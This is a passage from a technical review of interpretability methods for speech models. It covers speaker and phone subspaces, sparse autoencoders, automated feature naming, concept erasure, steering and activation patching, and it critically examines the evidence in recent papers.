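Across the three languages, separation falls as dependence rises. But two unrelated rankings of three languages would match in this way one time in six, and Gubian and colleagues call the evidence far from conclusive.

The averaging could also produce this order by itself. If a tone occurs mostly in syllables that end in [p], [t] or [k], its average activation partly reflects those consonants, even in a model that represents tones and phones in perpendicular directions. The effect grows with the dependence between tones and phones in the recordings, which would explain why the test language mattered more than the training language. Researchers could avoid this by averaging each tone within each syllable type and then weighting the types equally.

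Independence between attributes can't be the only reason they have separate directions. The voicing of neighbouring English consonants is correlated, yet Choi and colleagues found nearly perpendicular vectors for the current phone and its neighbours.

Other attributes overlap by definition. *Speaker Group Encoding in Self-supervised Speech Recognition Models* (2026) compared the main directions for gender, native-speaker status and speaker identity. They were closely aligned at layer 10, but at layer 21, where the researchers had used adversarial training to discourage the network from encoding the groups, gender and native-speaker status were less aligned with the strongest speaker direction. For gender, this means only that it lies more along the other speaker directions, whereas the paper infers that both attributes had moved to directions orthogonal to speaker identity. The difference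 between the averages for women and men, when calculated from the same recordings, always lies inside the speaker subspace because each average is a weighted mean of the averages for individual speakers.

### What remains inside and outside a subspace

Perpendicular directions don't guarantee that a subspace contains all the information about its attribute, or nothing else. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, test both with four probe scores. For a speaker subspace, these are:

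| | Probe inside the subspace | Probe on everything outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker accuracy | retention (ideally high) | leakage (ideally low) |
| Phone error | purity (ideally high) | interference (ideally low) |

One study compared five ways of finding phone and speaker subspaces in layer 11 of HuBERT, using 40 speakers to find the subspaces and 40 others to train and test the probes. The best methods found phone subspaces that held most of the phone information. None found a good speaker subspace. The directions that separated the first 40 speakers missed much of what distinguished the other 40.

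Liu and colleagues' experiments show the same limit. After they removed speaker directions derived from 251 other people, a probe still identified the speaker in about a third of frames, compared with 2.5% for guessing among 40 speakers.

Naowarat and colleagues then used 1,172 speakers and expanded the speaker subspace to as many as 700 of HuBERT's 768 dimensions. Larger subspaces contained more speaker information but also more phone information. Removing up to 500 dimensions did little damage to phone recognition, so HuBERT must represent phones with a lot of redundancy. Several different subspaces can support an accurate phone probe, so it is misleading to speak of *the* phone subspace.

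Their results also qualify the earlier studies. Liu and colleagues introduced a method that finds a speaker subspace by taking the principal components of the averages, but a probe could still decode phones from that subspace.

### How the measurements fit together

A layer can represent speakers and phones in nearly perpendicular subspaces and vary mostly with the phone, yet speakers can still be easier to decode from it than phones. Suppose one direction in a layer represents voicing, and a perpendicular direction represents which of two people is talking. Values along each direction also have some random variation, and all four combinations of voicing and speaker are equally common.

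| | Voicing direction | Speaker direction |
|---|---|---|
| Averages of the two classes | +5 and −5 | +1 and −1 |
| Standard deviation within a class | 5 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy of the best linear probe | 84% | 98% |
| Share of the total variance | 49% | 2% |

Accuracy depends on the gap between the classes relative to the variation within them, while the share of variance depends on the size of the gap. Multiplying every value along the speaker direction by 10 would raise the speaker's share of the variance from 2% to 57% and leave the accuracy at 98%. Tilting one direction towards the other would change the angle between them but not the accuracy, because a linear probe without a penalty on its weights can undo any invertible linear change to the activations.

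The example also suggests how a probe can find phones in a speaker subspace that is almost perpendicular to the phone subspace. Suppose the estimated speaker direction has a similarity of 0.26 to the voicing direction, the highest value Liu and colleagues found. Along this direction, voicing shifts the activation by 0.26 × 5 = 1.3 either way, while the speaker shifts it by only 0.97. A probe that used only this direction would be right about voicing on 77% of frames.

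## Finding directions first and naming them afterwards

A probe can only find attributes that are already on the researcher's list. Some researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions from unlabelled activations, and then look for a name for each direction. The directions may correspond to familiar attributes or to ones that nobody had thought to list.

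### Rewriting an activation as a few entries

A sparse autoencoder turns an activation h into a longer list of numbers z, and then turns z back into an approximation of h:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one entry in the dictionary, a direction in activation space. Each number in z is the amount of one entry, and the function σ sets most of these amounts to zero. An entry is active in a frame if its amount is above zero. Papers call the entries "features", but the word has a different meaning here than in "phonological features".

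Training minimises

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |z_j|

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many amounts or large ones. Many recent versions drop the second term and keep only the k largest amounts.

For example, take an activation of three numbers, (1.9, 2.3, 2.6), and a dictionary of four entries with k = 2. The offsets are zero and the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, which keeps the arithmetic short.

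| Entry | Direction | Product with the activation | Amount kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0) | 1.90 | 0 |
| B | (0, 1, 0) | 2.30 | 0 |
| C | (0, 0, 1) | 2.60 | 2.60 |
| D | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2.98 | 2.98 |

The reconstruction is 2.60 × C + 2.98 × D = (1.79, 2.38, 2.60), with a squared error of about 0.02. Entries A, B and C would reproduce the activation exactly, but that takes three entries instead of two. If D turned out to be active mainly during [s], a researcher might name it "[s]", but the training does not use that name.

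The dictionary has more entries than the activation has numbers because a network may fit more attributes into a layer than the layer has dimensions, by letting the attributes' directions overlap. This idea is called the superposition hypothesis.

### Dictionaries for HuBERT and Whisper

Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026), in *AudioSAE*, trained a separate autoencoder on each encoder layer of the 12-layer HuBERT and of Whisper small. Each autoencoder represents an activation of 768 numbers with 6,144 entries, of which an average of 50 are active per frame. The training audio totaled about 2,800 hours, roughly 40% speech, 45% music and 15% other sounds.

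Names are of little use if a second training run produces different entries. To check this, Aparin and colleagues trained the HuBERT autoencoders again from a different random seed. They counted two entries as matching if the frames where both were active made up more than half of the frames where at least one was. On speech, the results were:

| HuBERT layer | 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
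| Entries with a match in the other run | 7% | 29% | 48% | 70% | 51% |

They summarise this by saying that over 50% of features stay consistent across seeds, which is true of layers 10 and 12 but not of the three earlier layers in the table. On recordings of environmental sounds, none of the five layers reaches 50%. For Whisper, they compared the final autoencoder only with an earlier checkpoint of the same run, so its stability across seeds is unknown. At most 3% of entries matched between HuBERT and Whisper at any of these layers.

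Stable dictionary entries don't necessarily have phonetic names. In *Interpretable Sparse Features for Probing Self-Supervised Speech Models*, Parra (2025) trained an autoencoder on the last feed-forward block of HuBERT and found that a small subset of high-variance units consistently aligned with phonetic events. This leaves most of the dictionary unnamed.

### Scoring a match

A researcher can match an entry to a numerical attribute such as pitch by correlating the attribute with the entry's amounts. For a category, Aparin and colleagues tried a series of thresholds on each entry, treated every sample above the threshold as a "yes", and accepted the match if F1 exceeded 0.5. The best entry for whispering, in HuBERT's fourth layer, reached an F1 of 0.6. They also found entries for laughter, sighs and sneezing, but no reliable ones for breathing or animal sounds.

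A fixed F1 cut-off is too lenient for common labels. If a share p of the samples has the label, an entry that is always active scores 2p/(1 + p), which exceeds 0.5 once p is above a third. Diwan, Harwath and Choi (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Acoustic Features in Autoregressive Voice-Cloning TTS Models*, correct for this by normalising:

normalised F1 = (F1 − F1 of always answering yes) / (1 − F1 of always answering yes)

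A sparse probe is an ordinary linear probe that receives only the k vector entries whose averages differ most between examples with and without the attribute. If it does well with k = 2, two entries are enough to predict the attribute.

Diwan and colleagues applied sparse probes to six speech-synthesis models that imitate a voice from a short recording. When the probes used only two inputs, autoencoder entries predicted human labels such as "whispered" better on average than principal components did in all six models. When the probes used all inputs, principal components and even random directions predicted attributes computed from the audio better than autoencoder entries did. The autoencoder therefore seems to concentrate information about some attributes in a few entries rather than uncover information that other methods miss.

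Combining many entries can inflate a score. Aparin and colleagues gave an entry a phoneme label if that phoneme accounted for more than half of its active frames. They counted a frame as correct if at least one active entry had the right label, which gave 92% for Whisper's last layer and 89% for HuBERT's. But if three labelled entries are active in a frame and each is independently right 60% of the time, at least one will be right 94% of the time (1 − 0.4³). A phone probe gives only one answer per frame, so its accuracy isn't comparable with these figures.

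### Chance matches in a large dictionary

Searching through thousands of entries will turn up some good matches by luck. Suppose a label divides ten speakers into two groups, and each entry is active or inactive for each speaker at random, with equal probability. Each entry has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching the label for all ten speakers, so a dictionary of 6,144 entries should contain about six perfect matches. Searching 12 layers, with a dictionary of that size for each, should turn up about 72.

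Adding speakers reduces the problem only slowly. If the entries were independent and roughly normal, the best correlation between a speaker attribute and 6,144 unrelated entries would still be around 0.37 with 100 speakers, and about 0.42 with 12 layers. As with probes, extra recordings of the same speakers help little.

The remedy is to choose the entry using one group of speakers and score it on another, as Diwan and colleagues do. A researcher can also repeat the whole search many times, shuffling the labels across speakers each time, and compare the best real match with the best shuffled ones.

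Aparin and colleagues took similar care when they compared entries with the brain activity of 19 people listening to an audiobook. They chose the time lag using one part of the recordings, tested it on another and corrected for the number of tests. About 1.5% of the 1,000 HuBERT entries and 1% of the 1,000 Whisper entries passed. These correlations are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are weaker evidence that the model and the brain represent the same thing, because an entry that only tracked the loudness of speech could also pass.

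A match can also be genuine but unrelated to what the speech model learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) compares autoencoders trained on Pythia, a family of text models, with ones trained on the same networks with random weights. In many settings, the two kinds scored similarly on reconstruction and on their automatically written names. Random networks preserve much of their input's structure, as the untrained baselines for phoneme probes also showed. The noise in [s] makes its frames resemble one another even in a random HuBERT, so an autoencoder trained on that network could well learn an entry for [s].

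These results concern text models, and the effect in speech could be larger or smaller. A direct test would be to train an autoencoder on a randomly initialised HuBERT and search it for the same labels. *AudioSAE* does not include this comparison. Good reconstruction cannot replace the test, because an autoencoder can reconstruct its input well while missing most of the true directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* shows this on synthetic data where the true directions are known. Three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7 to 9% of them, while explaining about 71% of the variance.

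### Names written by a language model

Matching entries to existing labels can't produce new names, so some researchers use another model to describe the sounds that activate an entry. In *AudioSAE*, an audio-captioning model described short clips, and a language model combined the descriptions into one name. This produced names missing from the dataset's labels, such as "ringing alarms" and "birds chirping". But the entry for the syllable "ba" was named "a man is speaking", because the captioning model was trained mainly on music and sound effects.

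Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied CosyVoice3, in which a language model reads text and generates speech tokens. Google's Gemini wrote a one-sentence name for each entry in the sparse autoencoder's dictionary, based on the entry's five strongest examples. Gemini then rated how well weaker examples, mixed with examples from other entries, fitted the name. At layer 20, the area under the ROC curve for these ratings was 0.92 for entries active on text, 0.65 for those active on speech and 0.56, little better than chance, for those active on both.

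Koriagin and colleagues acknowledge that this evaluation is circular, because the same Gemini model wrote the names and scored them. If Gemini tends to label breathy voices "nasal", it would give that name to a breathiness entry and then use it to pick out the other breathy clips, so the wrong name would score highly. A high score still shows that the clips share something Gemini can detect, but an independent listener has to check whether the name is right.

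Diwan and colleagues also used Gemini for both steps, but they added human listeners and compared the autoencoder with other sets of directions. They tested 500 directions per set, all taken from the model Qwen3-TTS. For each direction, Gemini had to pick out the one clip of eleven that didn't belong, judge whether new clips fitted the name, and produce a similar name from other clips.

| Directions | Odd clip found | New clips judged correctly | Passed all three tests |
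|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 43% | 63% | 92 of 500 |
| Random | 25% | 60% | 17 of 500 |
| Principal components | 8% | 50% | 1 of 500 |
| Guessing | 9% | 50% | – |

The autoencoder did best, although more than 80% of its entries failed. The comparison probably favours it somewhat, because its contrast clips were ones in which the entry was completely inactive, while those for the other directions could be any clips at or below the average. The 17 random directions that passed show that a direction can have a sensible name without being a unit of the model.

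Human listeners judged clips correctly 64.4% of the time for entries that had passed the automatic tests and 51.0% of the time for entries that had failed. The tests therefore select better names, but people often couldn't hear what the names described.

The tests also pass some kinds of entry more often than others. Of the 92 that passed, 72 described a type of voice, such as British narration or a gravelly male voice. When Diwan and colleagues extended the tests to the rest of the layer, entries limited to a few clusters of similar voices made up 19.5% of those tested but 63.7% of the 684 that passed. The researchers suggest that timbre may be easier for Gemini to detect and describe. The successfully named entries are therefore a biased sample of the dictionary.

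A good name doesn't guarantee that an entry influences the output either. In Qwen3-TTS, two entries predicted the duration of an utterance well, but adding their directions during generation barely changed it. Across 55 attributes, the rank correlation between how well entries predicted an attribute and how well they steered it was only about 0.2. Other entries have strong effects. In CosyVoice3, increasing a "laughter" entry raised a separate classifier's estimate of the probability of laughter from 0.02 to 0.79.

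### Recognising a vowel and erasing it

If each concept had exactly one entry, deleting that entry would remove the concept. Aparin and colleagues tested this with recordings of five people saying the letters of the alphabet. They ranked the entries of a HuBERT autoencoder by how well each separated the letter "A" from the other vowels. Then they removed entries in that order and retrained a linear classifier after each removal.

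Erasing "A" almost completely required removing 1,152 entries, about 19% of the dictionary. The classifier could still recognise the other vowels until more than 27% of the entries were gone. The paper's abstract says that erasing a concept requires removing "only 19-27% of features", but 27% is the point at which recognition of the other vowels begins to decline. The gap between the two figures is the evidence that "A" is partly separate from the other vowels.

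In the reverse experiment, one or two of the highest-ranked entries were enough to recognise a vowel with high accuracy. A single entry can detect "A" very well even though hundreds of others also contain information about it. This rules out the strict view that each concept is confined to one entry, at least for this dictionary and these recordings.

The 19% figure probably overstates how widely the information is spread. The classifier had no penalty on its weights and more inputs than training examples, so it could exploit very weak patterns, and Aparin and colleagues report that it was numerically unstable. With a standard penalty, 160 to 400 removals were enough, or 3 to 6% of the dictionary. However, they trust the 19% figure more, because a penalty can hide information that a stronger classifier would recover.

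The choice of concept also matters. The English letter "A" is pronounced as a diphthong, which starts as one vowel and glides towards another, so even a dictionary with one entry per vowel quality would need several entries for it. If phones are sums of phonological vectors, as the analogies of Choi and colleagues suggest, "A" would also share entries with other vowels. Repeating the experiment with a property such as voicing, on many more speakers, would better test whether each concept has its own single entry.

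### Reducing Whisper's false transcripts

Whisper often detects speech in recordings that contain only noise and writes fluent text for them. In *AudioSAE*, Aparin and colleagues trained a classifier to predict these errors from the autoencoder's entries, picked the 100 entries with the largest weights and shifted them in the opposite direction. False detections fell from 37% to 11% of recordings on average, while the word error rate on clean speech rose from 5.1% to 5.5%. Tripling the strength of the shift nearly eliminated false detections but raised the word error rate to 98.4%.

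Some of the reduction may come from the autoencoder itself rather than from steering. The appendix reports that on one of the three noise datasets, passing the activations through the autoencoder without changing any entry cut false detections from 51% to 36%.

Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, used the same kind of autoencoder but changed only 10 to 25 entries. They counted a false transcript whenever Whisper's internal filter would accept a non-speech recording as speech.

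| Model | False transcripts | Word errors, clean English | Character errors, Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper small | 72.6% → 14.1% | 3.5% → 4.5% | 22.0% → 79.0% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 86.9% → 27.3% | 2.1% → 3.7% | 9.3% → 59.9% |

Adding a difference of means directly to the activations worked less well, leaving 40.6% false transcripts in the small model even when applied at three layers. But the autoencoder's entries were not clearly better than the raw activations at predicting the errors. The area under the ROC curve was 0.74 with the entries and 0.76 with the raw activations in the small model, and 0.80 and 0.77, respectively, in the large one.

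The damage to Mandarin shows how much a dictionary depends on its training audio. Inserting the autoencoder increased both models' Mandarin error rates even without steering, and the researchers suspect this is because its training data contained no Chinese speech. The reduction in false transcripts provides little evidence about the names, because a classifier trained on labelled errors selected the entries, and the researchers could steer them without knowing what they represented.

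### Sparse dictionaries for speaker embeddings

Wu, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *LISE*, argue that sparse autoencoders are unsuitable for speaker embeddings. Earlier studies used only a few dozen words to describe voices, and voices vary gradually, so Wu and colleagues see no use for thousands of sparse entries. Their alternative writes a speaker embedding e as a sum of 35 components:

ê = Wc, with every weight in c at least 0

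L = ‖e − ê‖² + λ‖WᵀW − I‖²

The second term pushes the components towards being at right angles to each other. Replacing e with ê raised the speaker verification error rate from 2.30% to 3.08% for one kind of speaker embedding and from 1.80% to 2.10% for another.

To test whether people could hear the components, Wu and colleagues played listeners the three speakers with the highest weights on a component and the three with the lowest. The listeners then sorted more speakers from the two extremes. They were right 83.9% of the time, compared with 59.1% for principal components and 49.0% for an earlier method with yes-or-no dimensions.

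The argument against sparse autoencoders is less well supported than these results. An autoencoder's amounts are continuous, like the 2.98 in the earlier example, so it can represent a voice that is slightly bright. The number of words for voices limits how many entries people can name, but not how many directions an embedding uses. Wu and colleagues also didn't include a sparse autoencoder in the comparison.

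Saget, Dugué and colleagues (2026), in *Functionnally-grounded evaluation of dimensional interpretability in sparse speaker representations*, tested sparse autoencoders on speaker representations, using three architectures. They conclude that sparsity and orthogonality are comparable strategies for making the dimensions interpretable. Of the measures they tried, they recommend MI-DCI, which measures how well the dimensions separate labelled speaker attributes. Their conclusion contradicts the claim that sparse autoencoders are unsuitable, but they used calculated measures, whereas the evidence for LISE comes from listeners.

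The listening test may partly measure how well people recognise gender. Participants described four of the five most recognisable components partly by gender, for example as "slower-paced female" or "male, creaky voice". If the three highest-weighted speakers are women and the three lowest are men, a listener can sort the rest by gender without hearing anything more specific. Repeating the test with speakers of one gender at a time, and including components from a sparse autoencoder, would show which method finds components that people can recognise by something other than gender.

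## Intervening on the model to test a probe

Neither an ordinary probe nor the encoding probe can show whether a model uses an attribute. The encoding probe measures how much the activations vary with an attribute, but not what later layers do with that variation. To find out whether the model uses the attribute, researchers change the activations partway through the model and compare the output with that of an unmodified run. They can remove the attribute (erasure), add its direction (steering), or copy in activations from a different recording (swapping).

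### Removing an attribute

Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced erasure as a test in 2021 and called it amnesic probing. They removed whatever predicted an attribute from one layer of a text model, ran the remaining layers as usual, and measured how much worse the model became at its own task. For the removal, they used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier, deletes the direction of the classifier's weights, trains a new classifier on what remains, and repeats.

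In the earlier two-unit example (x₁ = z + n + e₁ and x₂ = n + e₂, where z is voicing and n is shared noise), one round of deletion doesn't remove all the information about voicing. The classifier's weights point along (1, −0.98), and deleting that direction leaves only the perpendicular one. Voiced and unvoiced frames still have different averages along it, so a new classifier is right on about 60% of frames. A second round deletes that direction too, which leaves nothing of the activation.

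*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) gives a way to erase an attribute in one step, so that no linear predictor of it can do better than one that gives the same answer for every frame. The paper proves that this holds exactly when all classes have the same average activation. The proof that equal averages are enough starts from the fact that a linear predictor's average output over a class equals its output for the class's average activation. With a convex loss such as cross-entropy, replacing every output in a class with their average can't increase the loss (Jensen's inequality). If the classes share one average activation, these average outputs are identical, so a constant answer does at least as well.

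Many changes would make the averages equal, and LEACE makes the one with the smallest mean squared size. For a yes-or-no attribute, it comes down to

erased h = h − c · [cᵀΣ⁻¹(h − m)] / [cᵀΣ⁻¹c]

where m is the mean activation, Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations and c lists the covariance of each unit with the label. The vector c points along the difference of means, and Σ⁻¹c points along the weights of a linear classifier. LEACE therefore measures the attribute with the filter and subtracts it along the pattern. For attributes with more categories, it rescales the activations to equal variance in all directions, projects out the directions that covary with the labels, and undoes the rescaling.

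In the two-unit example, LEACE replaces unit 1 with its best estimate from unit 2, giving (0.98x₂, x₂). The noise therefore stays in both units and only the voicing disappears. Setting unit 1 to zero would also make the averages equal, but the mean squared change would be 5.1 instead of 1.2.

The size of the change can affect the result. Belrose and colleagues repeated amnesic probing on the 12-layer BERT, erasing parts of speech from one layer at a time. INLP removed 360 of the 768 dimensions in 20 rounds, and a classifier could still predict parts of speech better than always guessing the most common one. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP did the most damage at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11, but the INLP result is weak evidence about parts of speech in particular because the method removed nearly half the dimensions. Probes recover parts of speech best from layers before layer 11, so the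 layer with the best probe score isn't where erasure has the largest effect.

They also erased part-of-speech information from every layer of larger text models, fitting each eraser to activations that the earlier erasers had changed. The prediction error of LLaMA 7B rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. An older method called SAL, which makes larger changes to the activations, raised it to 3.24, which is worse than the 2.90 from predicting each token by its frequency alone. An eraser that changes the activations too much can thus make a model appear to depend on an attribute far more than it does.

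### Adding a direction and swapping activations

In steering, a researcher adds a multiple of an attribute direction v, usually a difference of means, to the activation:

h ← h + αv

If the model uses the attribute, its output should shift steadily as α grows. Choi and colleagues added phonological vectors in the same way, but a separate vocoder produced the sound, so their experiment doesn't test what WavLM's own output depends on.

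In a swap, also called activation patching, the researcher runs the model on two recordings that differ in the attribute, stores the activations from the first run, and copies some of them into the second. The copied activations come from real speech, whereas a steered activation may be unlike any the model produces on its own. A swap also copies every other difference between the recordings, so they must match closely in everything except the attribute.

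### Assimilated consonants in wav2vec 2.0

English speakers often say "thin packet" as "thim packet" because their lips are already closing for the [p]. This is called place assimilation. Listeners usually still understand "thin". *Perception of Phonological Assimilation by Neural Speech Recognition Models* (Pouw, de Heer Kloots and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a 12-layer wav2vec 2.0 model, fine-tuned to transcribe speech into letters, also restores the original consonant.

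The experiment used 48 recordings in which the next word explains the changed consonant and 48 in which it doesn't (such as "thim leaflet"). The model restored the original consonant more often in the first group, but still did so in 40% of the second. Knowledge of words may account for the restorations in the second group, because the altered forms were not English words. In a further experiment, the altered form was also an English word ("a quick rum picks you up", for "run"), and the model restored the original much less often. Adding a sentence beforehand that made "run" more likely had no effect.

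Next, they trained probes to distinguish pairs such as [n] and [m]. When the model wrote "thin" for a spoken "thim", the probes detected [m] in the early and middle layers and [n] in the last ones. The result for the very last layer is almost inevitable, since the model chooses the letter "n" from those activations. The probes also can't show which part of the recording caused the change from [m] to [n]. The swaps were designed to find this out:

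1. Run the model on "thim packet", which it transcribes as "thin packet", and store the output of every component in every layer.
2. Run it on "thim leaflet", which it transcribes as "thim leaflet".
3. Repeat the second run, but replace one component's output at selected frames with the stored one, and check whether "m" becomes "n".

Each layer has 12 attention heads, which move information between frames, and one feed-forward block, which processes each frame separately. Replacing the output of a feed-forward block in layers 1 to 5 could change "m" to "n" if the replacement covered the [p] of "packet", about seven frames. Replacing a single frame was not enough, and replacing the whole word had no greater effect than replacing the [p]. From layer 6 onwards, replacements worked only inside "thim". By then, information about the [p] had apparently reached the frames of the [m]. Two attention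 heads, in layers 4 and 5, seem to have moved it there.

For this pair, the swaps show that one neighbouring sound is a sufficient cue, which no probe score could have shown. Pouw and colleagues report the same pattern for the feed-forward blocks in several other examples, but the attention heads that mattered varied from one example to another. They also chose pairs on which the model behaved as expected. In another carrier sentence, the same model wrote "thin" before "leaflet" as well.

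The swaps don't show which property of [p] matters. If the model uses the fact that [p] is made with the lips, activations from [b] should work as well as those from [p], and activations from [k] should not. Copying activations from the [l] of "leaflet" into the "packet" run would test whether the cue is also necessary.

### Erasing text from speech language models

A speech language model passes vectors from an audio encoder to a text language model, which writes an answer. The model could use the tone of voice directly, or it could in effect transcribe the speech first and answer from the words. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, tested this on two such models, Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio, by using LEACE to erase text-predictive directions at nine layers at once. He found these directions using the first word of each utterance as the label. As controls, he erased directions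 that predict pitch and energy, and as many random directions as there were text directions.

These are Ultravox's accuracies in per cent. The brackets give the number of possible answers for each task and the number of dimensions erased:

| Task | Nothing erased | Text erased (159) | Random directions erased (159) | Pitch and energy erased (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topic (4) | 82.9 | 0.0 | 78.9 | 70.0 |
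| Sentiment (2) | 86.1 | 0.0 | 84.6 | 70.4 |
| Common sense (5) | 70.4 | 0.1 | 58.6 | 50.8 |
| Emotion (7) | 40.8 | 0.0 | 18.9 | 37.7 |
| Sarcasm (2) | 57.2 | 0.3 | 51.2 | 53.2 |

Billa concludes that the text directions are causally necessary. But a model that had lost only the content of the recording would still get about half the sentiment questions right by guessing. A score of 0% suggests that it no longer gave usable answers. The erasers also stayed on while the model was writing, so they may have removed directions it needs to produce any text. Erasing only at the audio positions would avoid this.

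The random control is weaker than it looks because removing 159 random directions from about 4,096 removes roughly 4% of the variance on average, and the text directions may account for much more. Even so, erasing random directions lowered scores by 12 points on common-sense questions and 22 on emotion. A better control would remove random directions that account for as much variance as the text directions.

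An experiment without erasure gives better evidence for an internal transcript. Billa applied Ultravox's output matrix to the activations of its last layer at the audio positions, a technique called the logit lens, and gave the resulting words to a separate copy of the underlying text model. That copy agreed with Ultravox almost perfectly on news topics (Cohen's kappa of 0.94) but far less on sentiment (0.14). A few keywords are enough to identify a topic, but a missing "not" can reverse the sentiment of a sentence.

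Pitch and energy remained decodable up to the last layer, with R² values of 0.31 and 0.83 respectively, yet erasing them lowered Ultravox's accuracy by only 3 points on emotion and 4 on sarcasm. Billa infers that the model hardly uses them. That is plausible for emotion, but on sarcasm the model was already close to guessing, so its accuracy could not fall much. The same two-dimensional erasure lowered accuracy by 13 to 20 points on the three tasks where the words alone should be enough. Billa suspects that artefacts of the synthetic voices used in those tasks explain the drop, so the erasure may be removing something other than tone of voice.

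### Prosody that rarely reaches the answer

Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, studied four models of the same general kind: Qwen2.5-Omni, Phi-4-multimodal, Audio Flamingo 3 and DeSTA2.5. They used recordings in which the same or nearly the same words occur as a question and as a statement, or with different emotions. For each model and corpus they asked two things. One is whether the logit lens separates the categories at some layer, at the position where the answer begins. The other is how much of the prosody appears in the answer:

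recovery = (recall with audio − recall with transcript) / (recall with transcript and written cue − recall with transcript)

The written cue states the prosody in words. A recovery of 100% means that the audio helps as much as being told.

In eight of the eleven combinations of model and corpus, the lens separated the categories with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of at least 0.81. In seven of those eight, the answers fell short of the reference. On questions and statements, three models recovered 30 to 36%. DeSTA2.5 recovered nothing and answered "statement" every time, although a linear probe separated its activations perfectly. Audio Flamingo 3 recovered 92% on one emotion corpus and 43% on another.

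Peng and Nuchged then steered the models at the layer where the lens worked best, adding the difference of means at the answer position. They split the emotions into two-way contrasts, which gave 18 tests, and steering raised the odds of the matching answer in all of them. For example, it raised Qwen2.5-Omni's recall of angry speech from 37% to 100%. Swapping in the activation from the same speaker's recording with the opposite emotion also moved the odds in the expected direction every time.

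Recall of 100% can be misleading, because a model that always answered "angry" would also reach it. Peng and Nuchged acknowledge that the answers for some neutral clips also changed to "angry", and describe the effect as a bias towards one answer rather than a restored ability to choose the right one.

The choice of layer also nearly guarantees the steering result. The logit lens works best where the model's output matrix already separates "question" from "statement". Adding the average difference between the two classes at such a layer should raise the odds of "question", especially since few layers remain. The same reasoning applies to the swaps. Steering at an earlier layer, where the lens can't yet recover the category, would be a more demanding test.

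"Underuse" may not be the right description either. Suppose the log-odds of "question" over "statement" are −1 for every spoken question and −3 for every spoken statement. The model always answers "statement", so its recall for questions is 0, but its AUC is 1. Adding 2 to all the log-odds would give +1 for questions and −1 for statements, making every answer correct. The model does use the prosody here, but a constant preference for "statement" keeps the prosody from changing its answers. Peng and Nuchged could test for this without intervening on the model, by choosing a cut-off for the final log-odds on some clips and applying it to others.

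### Steering the speed of synthetic speech

In *Controlling Speaking Rate in Autoregressive TTS via Activation Steering*, Verdini, Asonitis and colleagues (2026) studied three text-to-speech systems that generate speech one token at a time. They made a faster and a slower copy of each of 500 recordings, without changing the pitch. The direction v is the difference between the average activations for the fast and slow copies, scaled to length one. The copies have the same words and voices, so v should mostly reflect tempo, although it could also contain artefacts of the speed change. A direction computed from naturally fast and slow speech changed the speaking rate in the same way, but more weakly than v did.

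They compared two ways of applying it. Let s be the activation's current position along v, measured from normal speech, Δ half the distance between the slow and fast averages, and k the requested strength:

adding: h ← h + kΔv

clamping: h ← h + (kΔ − s)v

If the target is −2 and the activation is already at −1.5, adding takes it to −3.5, while clamping takes it only to −2. The difference builds up because each token influences the ones after it. The table shows the results at k = −2, a strong request for slow speech.

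| System | Rule | Words per second | Word error rate | Never finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS | none | 3.54 | 6.6% | 0% |
| | adding | 0.56 | 86.1% | 92% |
| | clamping | 2.14 | 8.6% | 0% |
| MOSS-TTS | none | 3.48 | 13.5% | 0% |
| | adding | 0.67 | 40.6% | 25% |
| | clamping | 2.05 | 9.1% | 0% |
| CosyVoice2 | none | 3.44 | 7.3% | 0% |
| | adding | 2.13 | 55.3% | 0% |
| | clamping | 2.46 | 16.2% | 0% |

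Clamping the direction slows the speech but leaves most of the words intelligible. A researcher who had tried only adding it might have concluded that the direction damages speech in general.

Verdini and colleagues also compared probing with steering at every depth. A linear probe distinguished fast from slow speech almost perfectly at nearly every block of all three systems. Steering changed the rate only in a band of blocks around the middle and had almost no effect in the first blocks, so the probe score didn't predict where steering would work. The early blocks may still help set the rate, because steering leaves the reference recording unchanged and later blocks can still take the tempo from it.

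### Incomplete erasure and collateral damage

An erasure may have no effect because it left the attribute in place, or a large effect because it removed something else. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measure both failures by applying separate probes, trained on different data, to the changed activations. They tested BERT, and the attribute was the grammatical number of a sentence's subject, which determines whether the verb should be "lock" or "locks".

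Completeness measures how close the separate probe's prediction comes to the intended one. After a perfect erasure, the probe should give singular and plural 50% each. For an attribute with two values, where p is the probability it gives to one of them,

completeness = 1 − 2|p − 0.5|

A probe that still gives 80% to "singular" yields a completeness of 0.4. The second measure is how little the predictions change for another property, here the number of a different noun in the sentence. Canby and colleagues call this selectivity, but it has nothing to do with the selectivity of control tasks. They combine the two measures in a harmonic mean. These are results for BERT's last layer, at each method's best setting:

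| Method | Change | Completeness | Other property preserved | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | erases | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | erases | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | switches to the other value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM (nonlinear) | switches to the other value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

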